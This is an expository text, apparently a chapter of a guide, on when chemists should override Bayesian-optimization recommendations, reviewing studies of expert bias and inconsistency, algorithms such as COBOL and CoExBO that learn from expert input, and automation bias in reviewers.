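Letting an expert's different reading of the data prevail over a recommendation makes sense only if experts' choices reflect what works. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, tested this for metal oxide crystals grown with organic molecules called amines. Of the 415 amines in 5,010 published structures, 70 appeared in 79% of the structures. To check whether chemists favour those amines because they work better, the researchers ran 548 experiments with 55 amines, choosing the acidity and quantities at random.

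Popularity did not predict success. At least one good crystal formed with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference that could easily be chance. All the amines were commercially available, and the popular ones weren't significantly cheaper.

Chemists' choices of conditions were just as narrow. In 557 earlier reactions from the group's notebooks, students had worked almost entirely at pH 8, following a published example, although the random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH. Engineers in the etching game had a related habit of changing only one or two settings at a time.

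The researchers then trained one model on 467 of the human-chosen reactions and another on 370 random ones, and tested both on 110 new experiments. The model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the other. The two models disagreed on 23 experiments. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. A chemist who overrides recommendations based on the instincts behind those choices might reject many good experiments.

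The study by Jia and colleagues is limited as evidence about overrides because it compared models trained on past choices, and no chemist in it overrode a recommendation. The random experiments also relied on expertise, since people set the limits and centred the random choices on published conditions. In a follow-up on two amines for which both models made distinct predictions of success, the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 for the model trained on random experiments. The results support letting experts exclude impossible or impractical conditions, but give little support for letting them pick favourites from the rest.

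### How often chemists agree with themselves

An expert's reading of the data should also be reasonably stable, because a decision that would have been different last month has little basis in the data. The best evidence on this comes from medicinal chemists, who routinely sort long lists of possible drug compounds. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes a review of about 22,000 compounds by 13 chemists at Pharmacia, a drug company. The researchers secretly added the same 250 compounds, all previously rejected by a senior chemist, to each of 11 lists. The chemists were not very consistent in which compounds they rejected.

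In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to pick promising fragments from about 4,000. Fragments are small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs. When chemists saw the same fragments twice, their two sets of choices had an average similarity of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity between different chemists' choices was 0.28. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on just 8% of the fragments, and they mostly agreed that these were bad.

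*What is your true decision metric*, an online forum post, objects that the lists contained groups of similar compounds, and nobody would want every compound in a group. Two chemists could then pick different members of a group for the same reason, which may explain some of the disagreement. Kutchukian and colleagues also argue that drug discovery often has several good answers, so disagreement doesn't prove a lack of expertise.

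Neither point explains their finding that the chemists' choices could be modelled with only one or two properties, although each chemist said they had considered about eight. The properties in the models bore no systematic relation to those the chemists had named. One chemist didn't mention size, the property that best predicted that chemist's choices. A person may therefore sincerely give a reason for an override that did not drive the decision.

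Comparing two compounds at a time may be easier than judging a long list. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) used this format with chemists at Novartis. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In two preliminary rounds, kappa was 0.40 and 0.32 between chemists, and 0.60 and 0.59 between chemists and their own earlier answers. Agreement was better than chance, but an override could still easily depend on which chemist reviews the recommendation.

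More recent work applies the format to experimental results. In *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026) have an expert choose the better of two measured spectra, and a statistical model turns the choices into scores. The model then makes these choices on the expert's behalf, and the expert periodically corrects them. Later comparisons can change the score of an earlier result, which limits the damage from one hasty judgment.

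These studies of medicinal chemists show that expert judgment is noisy, which is a reason to ask for more than a hunch before replacing a recommendation. None of them tested whether the chosen compounds became better drugs.

### Why good exploration can look like a mistake

Experts have an advantage early in a campaign, when the model has almost no data. The review *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a test that compared 50 expert chemists with 50 runs of Bayesian optimization on a direct arylation. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the 15th experiment, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. A laboratory that judged the algorithm after five experiments could easily have started overriding it just before it began to outperform the chemists.

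Even a well-chosen exploratory experiment often falls short of the best result so far. On the model's original numbers, B would fall short 80% of the time, and three such experiments in a row, in unrelated parts of the search space, would all fall short about half the time.

Some recommended experiments look unfamiliar because the algorithm proposes them where there are few results. Lowe (2015), writing about drug discovery, admits he has probably rejected structures out of fear of the unfamiliar more often than he realizes. He cites metformin, a widely used drug that looks strange to medicinal chemists. In the spacecraft shield project described earlier, the expert seemed to ignore the algorithm's designs for eight batches before borrowing from them.

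One poor result can then lead to a run of overrides. The chemist approves B, gets 58%, and rejects the next exploratory proposal because the last one failed. Without further exploration, the algorithm cannot produce a success that would restore trust. The chemist's mistaken rejections also go unnoticed, because nobody learns what those experiments would have yielded. Algorithm aversion can take hold this way without anyone deciding to stop using the software.

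Giving up on exploration after one failure can greatly reduce the chance of finding a better result. Suppose the campaign has room for five exploratory experiments with B's odds, in separate parts of the search space. The chance that at least one beats 80% is 68%, but it falls to 20% if the chemist stops exploring after the first failure.

Before losing trust in the model, the chemist should compare B's yield with the model's prediction. A yield of 58% is one standard deviation below the predicted 70%, and a result at least that low should happen about one time in six. The failure has already lowered the model's predictions near B, so a chemist who rejects the next proposal because of B counts the same failure twice, unless it revealed a problem that the model can't represent. But repeated results outside the stated intervals are a reason to repair the model before approving more experiments.

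Exploration can still be excessive. In the original tungsten diselenide campaign, ordinary Bayesian optimization grew many poor films because good ones needed a narrow range of conditions and the model had only tens of samples. Harris and colleagues call this highly undesirable when the budget is small. A chemist with four experiments left can reasonably object to an exploration weight β that suits forty, but the remedy is to lower β for all candidates, because rejecting the ones that look odd would leave β unchanged.

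### Recording an override

A short written procedure makes it harder for a hunch to pass as outside information:

1. State the reason in one sentence that someone else could check.
2. Say whether the model could have known it, meaning whether the information is already in the data, the parameter ranges or the objective.
3. If it isn't, override and choose a replacement. If it is, approve the experiment unless the model has failed a calibration check.
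4. Record the rejected candidate with its prediction, the reason and the replacement.
5. When the same reason comes up repeatedly, turn it into a constraint or a new measurement.

Hazards need a separate rule, because a dangerous experiment should not run whatever its score.

Suppose the software recommends B by its upper confidence bound, and the chemist objects that the yield will probably be poor. That objection fails at step 2, because the model already predicts 70% and ranks B first for its uncertainty. The chemist then gives a better reason. The purification step can handle a crude product with at most 3% impurity, and recent runs at 45, 50 and 55 °C gave 0.8%, 1.2% and 1.8%. If the impurity keeps rising by half every 5 °C, it will reach about 2.7% at 60 °C and 6% at 70 °C. The model was fitted to yields alone, so this is outside information and the override stands. The entry might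 read as follows (the impurity figures and C's conditions are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rejected | B: 70 °C, 3.3 min, 9 equivalents |
| Prediction when rejected | 70% yield, 90% interval 50 to 90%, upper confidence bound 94 |
| Reason | Impurity likely to exceed the 3% limit |
| Could the model have known? | No, impurity is not in its data |
| Chemist's forecast for B | 65% yield, 6% impurity |
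| Run instead | C: 60 °C, 2.6 min, 7 equivalents; predicted yield 78%, upper confidence bound 90 |
| Check | Measure impurity in C; reconsider B if it is below 2% |

As in the calibration check, the prediction has to be saved at the time. The chemist's forecast matters too, because if C gives 1.5% impurity, the forecast was too pessimistic and B is worth reconsidering.

If impurity leads the chemist to reject two more proposals, the laboratory should stop handling it case by case. It could cap the temperature at 60 °C for a few rounds while it collects impurity data, then add a second surrogate model for impurity and require a minimum probability of meeting the impurity limit, as Stricker and colleagues do for purity. Software may eventually help sort chemists' reasons for rejecting proposals. Nahal, Heinonen and Kabeshov, in *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop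 Assisted Drug Discovery*, break chemists' preferences down into separate properties, which also allows each expert's views to carry more weight on the properties that expert knows best.

A constraint can also make a habit permanent. If the students who always worked at pH 8 had made that a rule, the algorithm would never have tested another pH. Each constraint therefore needs a review date, and the chemist should do one run just above the temperature cap, perhaps at 65 °C, before making the cap permanent.

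The breaks between phases of a campaign are a natural time for this review. *Human-AI collaborative autonomous synthesis with pulsed laser deposition for remote epitaxy* (2025) describes a real thin-film campaign that ran in six phases, each with its own parameter limits. The researchers reviewed progress with the AI after each phase. In simulations based on the final model, the campaign's choices beat random sampling, but that comparison doesn't separate the value of the reviews from the value of the optimizer.

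The laboratory can also use the record of overrides to find the underlying problem. If eight of twelve overrides concern the same unreliable pump, the laboratory should repair the pump. If experts mostly wrote only that a proposal looked wrong, the laboratory should check the model's calibration and, if it is good, ask the experts to approve more of the proposals they dislike.

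## Teaching the algorithm from accepted and rejected experiments

Colleagues can read in the written entry why the chemist rejected candidate B, but the surrogate model can't use that explanation. The algorithm may therefore learn nothing from repeated rejections and keep recommending B.

Removing B's whole region from the search because the chemist rejected B would stop the repeats, but it is risky if the chemist is wrong. In the real reaction, the 93% yield lay in B's direction, so one confident rejection early on could have made the campaign miss its best result.

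A known fact, such as a pump's limit, can become a constraint, but a forecast is harder to handle because it might be wrong. If the chemist rejects B because they expect a poor yield, the algorithm should treat that as evidence and become less likely to propose similar experiments. It should still be able to propose them, especially once results contradict the chemist.

### Beliefs stated before the campaign

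An expert can state a belief before the first experiment, in the form of a prior over where the best conditions lie. In πBO, a method from 2022, the expert supplies a function π(x) that is high where they expect the optimum. As Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024), in *Looping in the Human*, describe it, the software multiplies each candidate's acquisition score by

π(x)^(γ/t)

Here t is the round number and γ sets how long the belief lasts. Suppose the chemist thinks B's region is a tenth as likely as C's to contain the best conditions, and γ is 10. In round 10 the exponent is 1, so B's score counts for a tenth as much as C's. By round 40 it counts for 56% as much, and by round 100 for 79%. The effect of a mistaken belief fades, but at the end of a 20-experiment campaign B's score is still cut by more than two-thirds.

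This fading happens regardless of the results, whereas HypBO responds to them. The expert marks promising regions, and the software divides its experiments between those regions and the whole space, relying less on the expert's regions as evidence against them builds up.

*HapBO* limits the damage in another way, by capping the expert's influence for the whole campaign. It multiplies the acquisition score by

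M(x) = (1 − α) + α π(x)

where π(x) runs from 0 to 1 and α, the trust in the belief, is at most 0.9. A region that the expert considers hopeless therefore keeps at least 10% of its score, and a very promising candidate there can still win. For expected improvement without measurement noise, a false belief can worsen the theoretical limit on regret by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α(1 − π*))

where π* is the value the expert gave to the true optimum. With α at 0.5 and π* at 0.2, the factor is 1.67. It can never exceed 10, and it is 1 if the expert gave the optimum full marks, however wrong the belief is elsewhere. An expert writing such a belief should therefore avoid giving a very low value to any region that might plausibly contain the optimum.

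A belief fixed at the start can't include what the chemist learns during the campaign. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out this limit in ColaBO, another method that accepts only an initial preference, and warns that repeatedly revising the preference could make the search unstable.

### Corrections made during the campaign

In *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation* (A V, Rana and colleagues, 2022), the expert can step in at any time. The expert can either replace the recommended experiment with a better one, or name a good point and a bad point for the next experiment and leave the choice to the algorithm.

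When an expert replaces a recommended experiment, the software refits the surrogate model, looking for length scales that give the expert's experiment a higher upper confidence bound than the recommended one. Suppose the laboratory has just run 50 °C, the algorithm recommends 52 °C, and the chemist changes this to 65 °C because the yield varies slowly with temperature. With a very short length scale, the yields at 52 °C and 65 °C would be about equally uncertain. With a longer one, the result at 50 °C largely determines the prediction at 52 °C, so an experiment at 65 °C is more informative. The chemist's change therefore moves the model towards a longer length scale, which alters its predictions across the whole search space.

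A V and colleagues mainly tested this with simulated experts who knew the right length scales and stepped in every third round. The tasks involved tuning a classifier on ten public datasets. On the credit dataset, the error was 18.1% with ordinary Bayesian optimization, 14.5% with the expert's experiments but no learning from the corrections, and 12.7% when the algorithm also learned from them. About two-thirds of the gain on that dataset therefore came from better experiments. When the simulated expert's knowledge was imprecise, the method did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization.

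However, each replacement puts a lasting constraint on the model. If the chemist is wrong about how yield varies with temperature, the software keeps favouring length scales that fit the chemist's belief, even after evidence against it begins to appear.

### Predicting what the expert would reject

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, ask the expert for much less. In their method, COBOL, the expert only labels a proposed experiment "accept" or "reject". The algorithm learns to predict these labels and uses the predictions alongside its model of the yield. (Xu and colleagues write the method for minimizing a quantity. The signs here are reversed so that higher yields are better.)

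COBOL starts with a model of the labels. It assumes that each set of conditions x has a hidden score g(x) for how much the expert dislikes it, and that the chance of a rejection is

P(reject x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of rejection, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −3 means 5%. Because the labels are partly random, the model allows for an expert who accepts an experiment one day and rejects a similar one the next. The earlier studies of medicinal chemists suggest that such inconsistency is realistic.

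Many functions g could fit a few labels. COBOL keeps every sufficiently smooth function that fits them nearly as well as the best one, and computes the lowest and highest values these functions take at each point, g_low(x) and g_high(x). The two values are close together where the expert has labelled similar experiments and far apart elsewhere. In the tests, the expert labelled 10 random points before the campaign to give the algorithm initial data.

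In each round, the algorithm then finds two candidates. Its own candidate is the one with the highest upper confidence bound, as in ordinary Bayesian optimization. The expert-guided candidate has the highest combined score:

Score(x) = UCB(x) − λ g_low(x)

The weight λ sets how much the expert's opinion counts. Using g_low keeps the algorithm from penalizing a region merely because the expert hasn't labelled anything there. In the example below, λ is 3 percentage points of yield per unit of g, and the g_low values are invented for a chemist who dislikes hot reactions.

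| Candidate | Upper confidence bound | g_low | Lowest plausible chance of rejection | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | −2 | 12% | 92 |
| B | 94 | 2 | 88% | 88 |
| C | 90 | −1 | 27% | 93 |

The algorithm's own candidate is B and the expert-guided candidate is C.

After choosing the expert-guided candidate x_exp, the algorithm updates the weight:

λ_next = max(0, λ + ζ g_low(x_exp))

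If the expert would probably reject the candidate even on the most favourable reading of the labels, λ rises and the next candidate moves closer to what the expert likes. Otherwise λ falls, as it does here because C's g_low is −1. The step size ζ is small, so with the default settings this step would lower λ only from its starting value of 1 to 0.98.

Xu and colleagues say that COBOL adjusts its trust in the expert based on data, but the update to λ uses only the expert's labels. COBOL therefore gives more weight to an expert who firmly rejects every promising experiment, even if the expert is wrong. Two tests that use the yield model protect against a mistaken expert.

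### When the algorithm asks, and when it doesn't

Before showing the expert-guided candidate to anyone, COBOL checks it as follows:

1. Its upper confidence bound must be at least as high as the best lower confidence bound anywhere in the parameter space. The lower confidence bound is μ − βσ, a pessimistic estimate of the yield, so this test removes candidates that are almost certainly worse than something already known.
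2. The standard deviation of the algorithm's own candidate must be no more than η times that of the expert-guided candidate. This test removes candidates that would teach the model too little. The default value of η is 3, and a higher value gives the expert more influence.

In the example, the best run so far gave 80%, which is treated here as exact. C's upper confidence bound of 90 easily passes the first test. C also passes the second, because B's standard deviation of 12 is less than three times C's standard deviation of 6.

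What happens next depends on the tests and on how well the algorithm knows the expert's opinion:

- If the candidate fails either test, the laboratory runs the algorithm's own candidate without asking the expert.
- If it passes both and the gap between g_low and g_high is above a set threshold, the algorithm asks the expert. An accepted experiment goes ahead. After a rejection the laboratory runs nothing, and the algorithm adds the label to its data and finds a new pair of candidates.
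- If it passes both and the gap is below the threshold, the laboratory runs it without asking.

In the last case, the algorithm is confident about the expert's answer, which could be "reject". The combined score makes such a candidate less likely to come up without ruling it out.

Suppose the chemist accepts C, which yields 79%, and the numbers for A and B barely change. C now has almost no uncertainty, so the expert-guided candidate becomes A, while the algorithm's own candidate is still B. A's standard deviation is only 2, and 12 is more than 3 × 2, so A fails the second test. The laboratory therefore runs B without giving the chemist a say, although the chemist would almost certainly have rejected it.

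COBOL keeps a mistaken expert from permanently closing off a region. As the laboratory runs more experiments in regions the expert likes, the model becomes less uncertain about them, and eventually the laboratory tests the algorithm's own candidate. If B then yields 60%, the model will lower its predictions for hot reactions, and the chemist's dislike will matter less because B's region will no longer look attractive. If B yields 88%, the campaign has found something the chemist would have missed.

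### What the no-harm guarantee promises

Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on COBOL's cumulative regret after n experiments:

R_n ≤ O(γ_n √n)

The O means "at most some constant times", and γ_n is the most information that n experiments could provide about the function being optimized (a different γ from the one in πBO). For the common kernel described earlier and d variables, the upper limit is √n (log n)^(d+1), apart from the constant. This grows more slowly than n, so the average regret per experiment shrinks towards zero.

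The limit doesn't depend on the expert's labels, and ordinary Bayesian optimization has a limit of the same form. Like BO-Muse, COBOL therefore has a no-harm guarantee if the reaction is as smooth as the theory assumes.

The guarantee covers the long-run rate of improvement, but the expert can still make the campaign worse by a constant factor. Xu and colleagues give this factor as (2 + η)/4, which is 1.25 at the default η of 3, but their proof seems to give 2 + η, or 5. The proof ends with a limit of 2(2 + η)β times the summed standard deviations of the experiments, while the same argument for the algorithm alone gives 2β times that sum. Both factors are worst cases and typical losses are probably much smaller, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that bad advice can make a campaign at most 25% worse.

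A second limit concerns the number of questions. If Q_T is the number of times the algorithm asks the expert in T rounds, then

Q_T ≤ O(γ_T² log(TN/δ))

Here γ_T is the equivalent information measure for the expert's opinions, N reflects how many different patterns of opinion the method allows for, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. With the same kernel, the limit grows like (log T)^(3(d+1)), so the share of rounds that need a question falls towards zero. Xu and colleagues call this a handover guarantee. It removes the need to choose the handover point by hand, as the researchers did in the etching game.

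Neither limit is much use for a campaign of ordinary length. With three variables and 100 rounds, (log T)^12 is about 90 million, so the formula doesn't rule out a question in every round. The practical evidence comes from simulations, in which the number of questions levelled off within 200 rounds on most of the five test functions but was still rising on the one with the most variables.

The researchers also varied the simulated expert's quality on a test function with four variables. Good labels sped up the search. With random or deliberately wrong labels, COBOL ended with about the same regret as the algorithm alone when they extended the search to 200 experiments, even with η set to 100.

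COBOL comes with no guarantee that good advice will help. Xu and colleagues argue that an expert often knows roughly where the good region is but not where the best point lies within it, so the advice saves time at the start without changing the long-run rate of convergence. They describe a variant that searches only where the expert would plausibly accept. Correctly ruling out half of the space roughly halves the upper bound on regret, but the variant has no way to correct the mistake if the expert rules out the half that contains the optimum.

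The main consequence for the person running the experiments is that COBOL treats a rejection as advice. The no-harm guarantee depends on the algorithm being free to run its own candidate without asking, so it can't protect anyone from a dangerous reaction. That protection requires a binding veto, which a later section covers, or parameter ranges that exclude the hazard.

### Battery experts who were right, then wrong

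Xu and colleagues tested COBOL with four battery researchers who had postdoctoral-level knowledge. Each of the four tasks was to adjust three variables to find the electrolyte with the highest ionic conductivity, a measure of how easily ions move through it. The conductivities came from functions fitted to published measurements, not from electrolytes mixed for the study.

Before seeing any results, the experts labelled 50 random mixtures for each task. A model fitted to those labels then substituted for the experts during the campaigns. The experts also chose mixtures without an algorithm, for comparison.

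The first task used a standard electrolyte, and the experts had a good idea of the best salt concentration and amount of the main solvent. The second replaced that solvent with methyl acetate, which was unfamiliar to all of them. They reasoned from the shape of the molecule and from similar solvents that conductivity would peak at a salt concentration of about 1.5 moles per litre, but it peaked at 1.35. In this task, the experts alone did better than ordinary Bayesian optimization. COBOL beat every other method in both tasks.

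The other two tasks involved newer classes of material, and the experts' own choices were worse than random. One material was a polymer containing ceramic nanoparticles. Most experts expected conductivity to rise steadily with the amount of ceramic and to be highest at an intermediate particle size. In the data, conductivity was highest at an intermediate amount of ceramic and rose steadily as the particles got smaller. The experts were right that particles might clump together, but the makers of the material had prevented the clumping expected from small particles by mixing it thoroughly in a ball mill. In the last task, on an ionic liquid, most experts expected steady trends where the data had peaks.

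CoExBO, described below, and the method by A V and colleagues trusted the experts most, and both struggled on these two tasks. Experts who were wrong also intervened more often with A V and colleagues' method, because they kept disagreeing with the model. COBOL performed about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization, as did a method that, like BO-Muse, split the experiments equally between the expert and the algorithm.

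An override can pass the written procedure in the previous section and still be wrong. The clumping argument would have passed, because it was specific, it was based on real physics that the model lacked, and a colleague could have checked it, but it was wrong about particle size. A good reason can justify replacing one experiment, but the laboratory should test that reason before using it to exclude a whole region.

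The study had only four experts, and the model that simulated their judgments stayed fixed throughout the campaign. A real researcher might have noticed after ten results that small particles were doing well. Xu and colleagues also simulated an expert who improves during the campaign, using a version of COBOL that kept only the five most recent labels. The results improved only slightly, and the expert had to answer many more questions.

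Labelling a mixture took between a few seconds and several minutes, whereas making and testing a prototype battery cell takes at least a week. A laboratory with slow experiments therefore has time to collect dozens of labels. Xu and colleagues have released their code with a tutorial. Their method chooses one experiment at a time and would need to be extended to choose batches.

### Choosing between pairs, with trust that fades

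In CoExBO, which Adachi and colleagues published a few months before COBOL, the expert compares experiments instead of accepting or rejecting them. The expert starts with 100 random pairs and picks the experiment in each pair that they think is more likely to be the best. A preference model turns these choices into a score for every possible experiment, based on how often the expert would choose it over the alternatives.

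In each round, the software then presents two candidates. One has the highest ordinary upper confidence bound. The other has the highest bound after the software rescales the preference score to the units of the result and mixes it into the surrogate model's prediction. The expert picks one, the laboratory runs it, and the software uses the choice to update the preference model.

The mixing is a weighted average in which the more certain source counts for more. The weight on the expert's preferences is

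w = σ² / (σ_pref² + γt²σ² + σ²)

where σ is the surrogate model's standard deviation, σ_pref is the preference model's, and t is the round. If the expert's answers are too few or too inconsistent to show a clear preference, σ_pref is large and the weight is small from the start. This is an improvement on πBO, which applies a vague belief as firmly as a well-founded one. If the preferences are perfectly clear, σ_pref is zero and the weight reaches its maximum, 1/(1 + γt²).

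| Round | Maximum weight on the expert, γ = 0.01 | Maximum weight on the expert, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 3 | 92% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 40 | 6% | 0.6% |

Adachi and colleagues use γ = 0.01. As the weight falls, the two candidates become more alike, until the expert's choice between them no longer matters. This gives CoExBO a no-harm guarantee too, but a weaker one than COBOL's. Its regret matches the ordinary method's only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse in the short term. In a 10-experiment campaign, an expert who is clear but wrong could have at least half the weight throughout.

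Four battery researchers used CoExBO on the standard and methyl acetate electrolytes later reused to test COBOL. CoExBO found good mixtures faster than eight other approaches, including the researchers working alone. Showing the researchers Shapley values and plots of both models helped them pick the better candidate more often and sped up the search further. After each result, they also saw an estimate of the probability that they had chosen correctly.

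People behaved less uniformly than a fitted model would. One participant at first relied heavily on the algorithm's suggestions, which Adachi and colleagues describe as automation bias. Another kept following their own preferences even after the surrogate model had improved. The weight given to the expert's preferences fades over time, which limits the harm from ignoring a better model. It does little about over-reliance, because an expert who always agrees with the algorithm adds no information.

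An expert shown a pair of experiments also has to choose one even when both look bad, and Xu and colleagues argue that people often can't rank two options consistently. Accepting or rejecting one experiment at a time avoids both problems. However, every comparison in CoExBO leads to an experiment, while an expert using COBOL may have to reject several candidates before the laboratory can run anything.

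### Fusion experiments with a budget of ten

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoExBO for work where experiments are extremely scarce. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a pellet of fuel until atomic nuclei fuse. A facility fires about 5 to 10 shots a day, and researchers get only a few days a year. Its method, HL-MBO, adjusts five settings that shape the laser pulse.

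HL-MBO replaces the usual surrogate model with a neural network already trained on related problems, so it can make useful predictions after a single shot. It also limits which pairs the physicists compare. They were reluctant to judge many random pairs, so they first named the ranges they considered promising and compared only points within them. The algorithm could still search outside those ranges. Two physicists compared 100 pairs in about an hour.

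With two experts choosing between the candidates in each round, HL-MBO found the best pulse in four shots, compared with nine for the other methods. One of those methods used the same type of neural network without any expert input. All the shots were simulated. The researchers altered the simulator's physics between training and testing to imitate the gap between simulation and reality, but a real facility may differ from its simulator in ways nobody anticipated.

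The team also tested HL-MBO with expert comparisons that covered only the worst part of the search space. It did less well, but it still beat CoExBO and on most of the six tasks matched a pretrained method that used no expert. This is a mild test, because the simulated experts presumably still judged most pairs correctly. A separate test varied how accurately experts compared pairs, with a minimum accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Neither test included experts who were consistently wrong, as the battery researchers were about particle size.

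HL-MBO keeps CoExBO's formula for fading out the expert's influence, with γ at 0.1, so the expert's weight is at most 9% by the tenth shot. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues use "no-harm" to mean only that this weight falls to zero and the search eventually follows the pretrained network. That is safe if the network is sound. But if it learned something false from the simulator, the physicists' objections may be the quickest way to notice, and the formula reduces their weight on a fixed schedule.

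### Fading on a schedule or learning from results

A fixed schedule is easy to understand and needs no data, but it gives the same weight to good and bad experts. A fast schedule would have discounted the battery experts' advice on methyl acetate too soon. It would still have given too much weight to their advice on the polymer, which was harmful from the first round.

To do better, the algorithm has to compare the expert's opinions with the experimental results. COBOL does this indirectly, without recording how often the expert has been right. Poor results in a region the expert likes lower that region's upper confidence bound until candidates there stop passing the tests.

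*In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) describes a neural network trained on many artificial problems, each with an adviser that could be anything from very helpful to misleading. In a new campaign, the network receives the adviser's score for every candidate. It compares the scores of finished experiments with their results to estimate how reliable the remaining scores are.

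An adviser can be reliable in one region and misleading in another, and a single trust weight can't represent that. In one test problem, the goal was a high yield of an intermediate product from a reactor, but the adviser knew only the conversion, meaning how much of the starting material had reacted. Yield and conversion rise together at first, but later the intermediate reacts away, so high conversion becomes a sign of lower yield. A chemist whose intuition comes from one range of temperatures could similarly mislead an algorithm at other temperatures.

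Blumer and colleagues report that the network used good advice effectively and withstood bad advice. But none of the advisers was a person, and the trained version handles at most three variables. It also needs a score for every candidate, up to 300 in these tests, so a laboratory would first have to fit a model to a smaller set of the expert's judgments.

Learning from results also requires results from experiments on which the expert and the model disagree. Rejected experiments produce no results, and a campaign of 10 or 20 experiments may include very few disagreements, so a schedule may be the only practical option.

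With CoExBO's formula, the laboratory can set that schedule by deciding when a confident expert's weight should fall to half. If that is round h, then

γ = 1/h²

For h = 10 this gives 0.01, the value Adachi and colleagues used, and for h = 5 it gives 0.04. In the direct arylation test described earlier, the chemists were ahead over the first five experiments and behind by the 15th, so an h of about 10 would have been reasonable. The polymer results suggest a much smaller h, perhaps 2 or 3, for a material that nobody in the group has worked with.

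## Detecting approval that has become automatic

An algorithm can learn from an expert's approvals only if the expert examined the proposals. In the campaign's records, approving a proposal without checking it looks the same as approving it after a careful review that found nothing wrong. A laboratory can tell the two apart only by testing its reviewers, and it helps to know first why careful people stop checking.

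### Why careful review doesn't last

A chemist with an hour to approve the 96 reactions planned for a screening plate has less than 38 seconds for each. Time pressure can lead people who follow bad advice into larger errors, even if it doesn't make them follow it more often. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. Experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their final answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

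A long run of good recommendations also reduces checking, and some of that reduction is reasonable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a piece of work has a flaw, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw. A reviewer who wants to lose as little time as possible overall should check each item for

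V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q is the share of items with a flaw, c is the time lost if a flaw gets through, and R is the time needed to fix a flaw the reviewer finds. When q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves.

Suppose a flaw takes 5 minutes to find, and running a flawed experiment takes 500 minutes more than correcting it beforehand. Then q† is 1%. The chemist should spend 11.5 minutes on each proposal if 10% have flaws, and 3.5 minutes if 2% do. Review time can therefore fall because fewer proposals have flaws, so a decline doesn't prove negligence.

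The harm comes from misjudging q, the share of proposals that have flaws. A chemist who believes q is 2% when it is actually 10% saves 8 minutes per proposal but finds only half of the flaws. Once the wasted experiments are counted, the chemist loses about 12 minutes per proposal. This mistake is easy to make because even when 10% of proposals have flaws, the first ten will all be sound 35% of the time. By Lijo's formula, the chemist would have to check about 300 proposals and find them all sound to be 95% confident that q was below 1%, and few campaigns run that many experiments.

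Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of documents, instead of none. A laboratory that uses a language model for its reviews may therefore have the same problem.

People also tend to miss targets that seldom appear. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this low-prevalence effect in baggage screening and mammography.

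Approving a recommendation is usually less work than overriding it. Approval may take one click, while an override requires a reason, a replacement experiment and perhaps an argument with a colleague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct errors in an AI's annotations when a correction took extra effort. The written override procedure described earlier has the same drawback because it adds work to each override. A laboratory that adopts it could also ask for a one-sentence reason for a random tenth of approvals.

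Slow results make the problem worse because the chemist approves more batches before learning about mistakes. If the chemist approves a batch every week and results take four weeks, they will approve three more before the first results arrive. Even then, a poor yield is hard to trace to a careless approval because it may come from a sensible exploratory experiment.

Finally, a reviewer needs an independent view to compare with the recommendation. A chemist can picture what a higher temperature will do to the pyrrolidine reaction. In the etching game, the programs changed many of the 11 parameters at once, so an engineer asked to approve a recipe would have had little basis for objecting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

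### Trained professionals given wrong advice

No experiment appears to have given laboratory scientists deliberately wrong recommendations about what to run next. The nearest evidence comes from one battery researcher, who relied heavily on CoExBO's suggestions at first. The best controlled evidence comes from medicine.

Training in the use of AI does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. The adjusted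 difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20).

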